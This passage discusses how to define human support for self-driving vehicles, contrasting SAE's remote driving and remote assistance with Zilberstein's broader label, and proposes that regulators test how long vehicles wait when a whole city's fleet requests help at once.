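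The case against the label is that it would group together arrangements that fail in different ways. A person steering a car remotely needs a fast connection throughout the manoeuvre, while a person advising one can usually tolerate a delay of a second or two. SAE calls the first remote driving and the second remote assistance. A label this broad would also lose much of its meaning, because almost every machine needs human help sometimes.

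The strict definition is more useful for deciding who is driving, and Zilberstein's is more useful for deciding whether the service can run without people. Neither shows how many machines can get help at once. A regulator could find out by requiring each company to test what happens when every vehicle in a city requests help within the same ten minutes, and to publish how long the vehicles wait.
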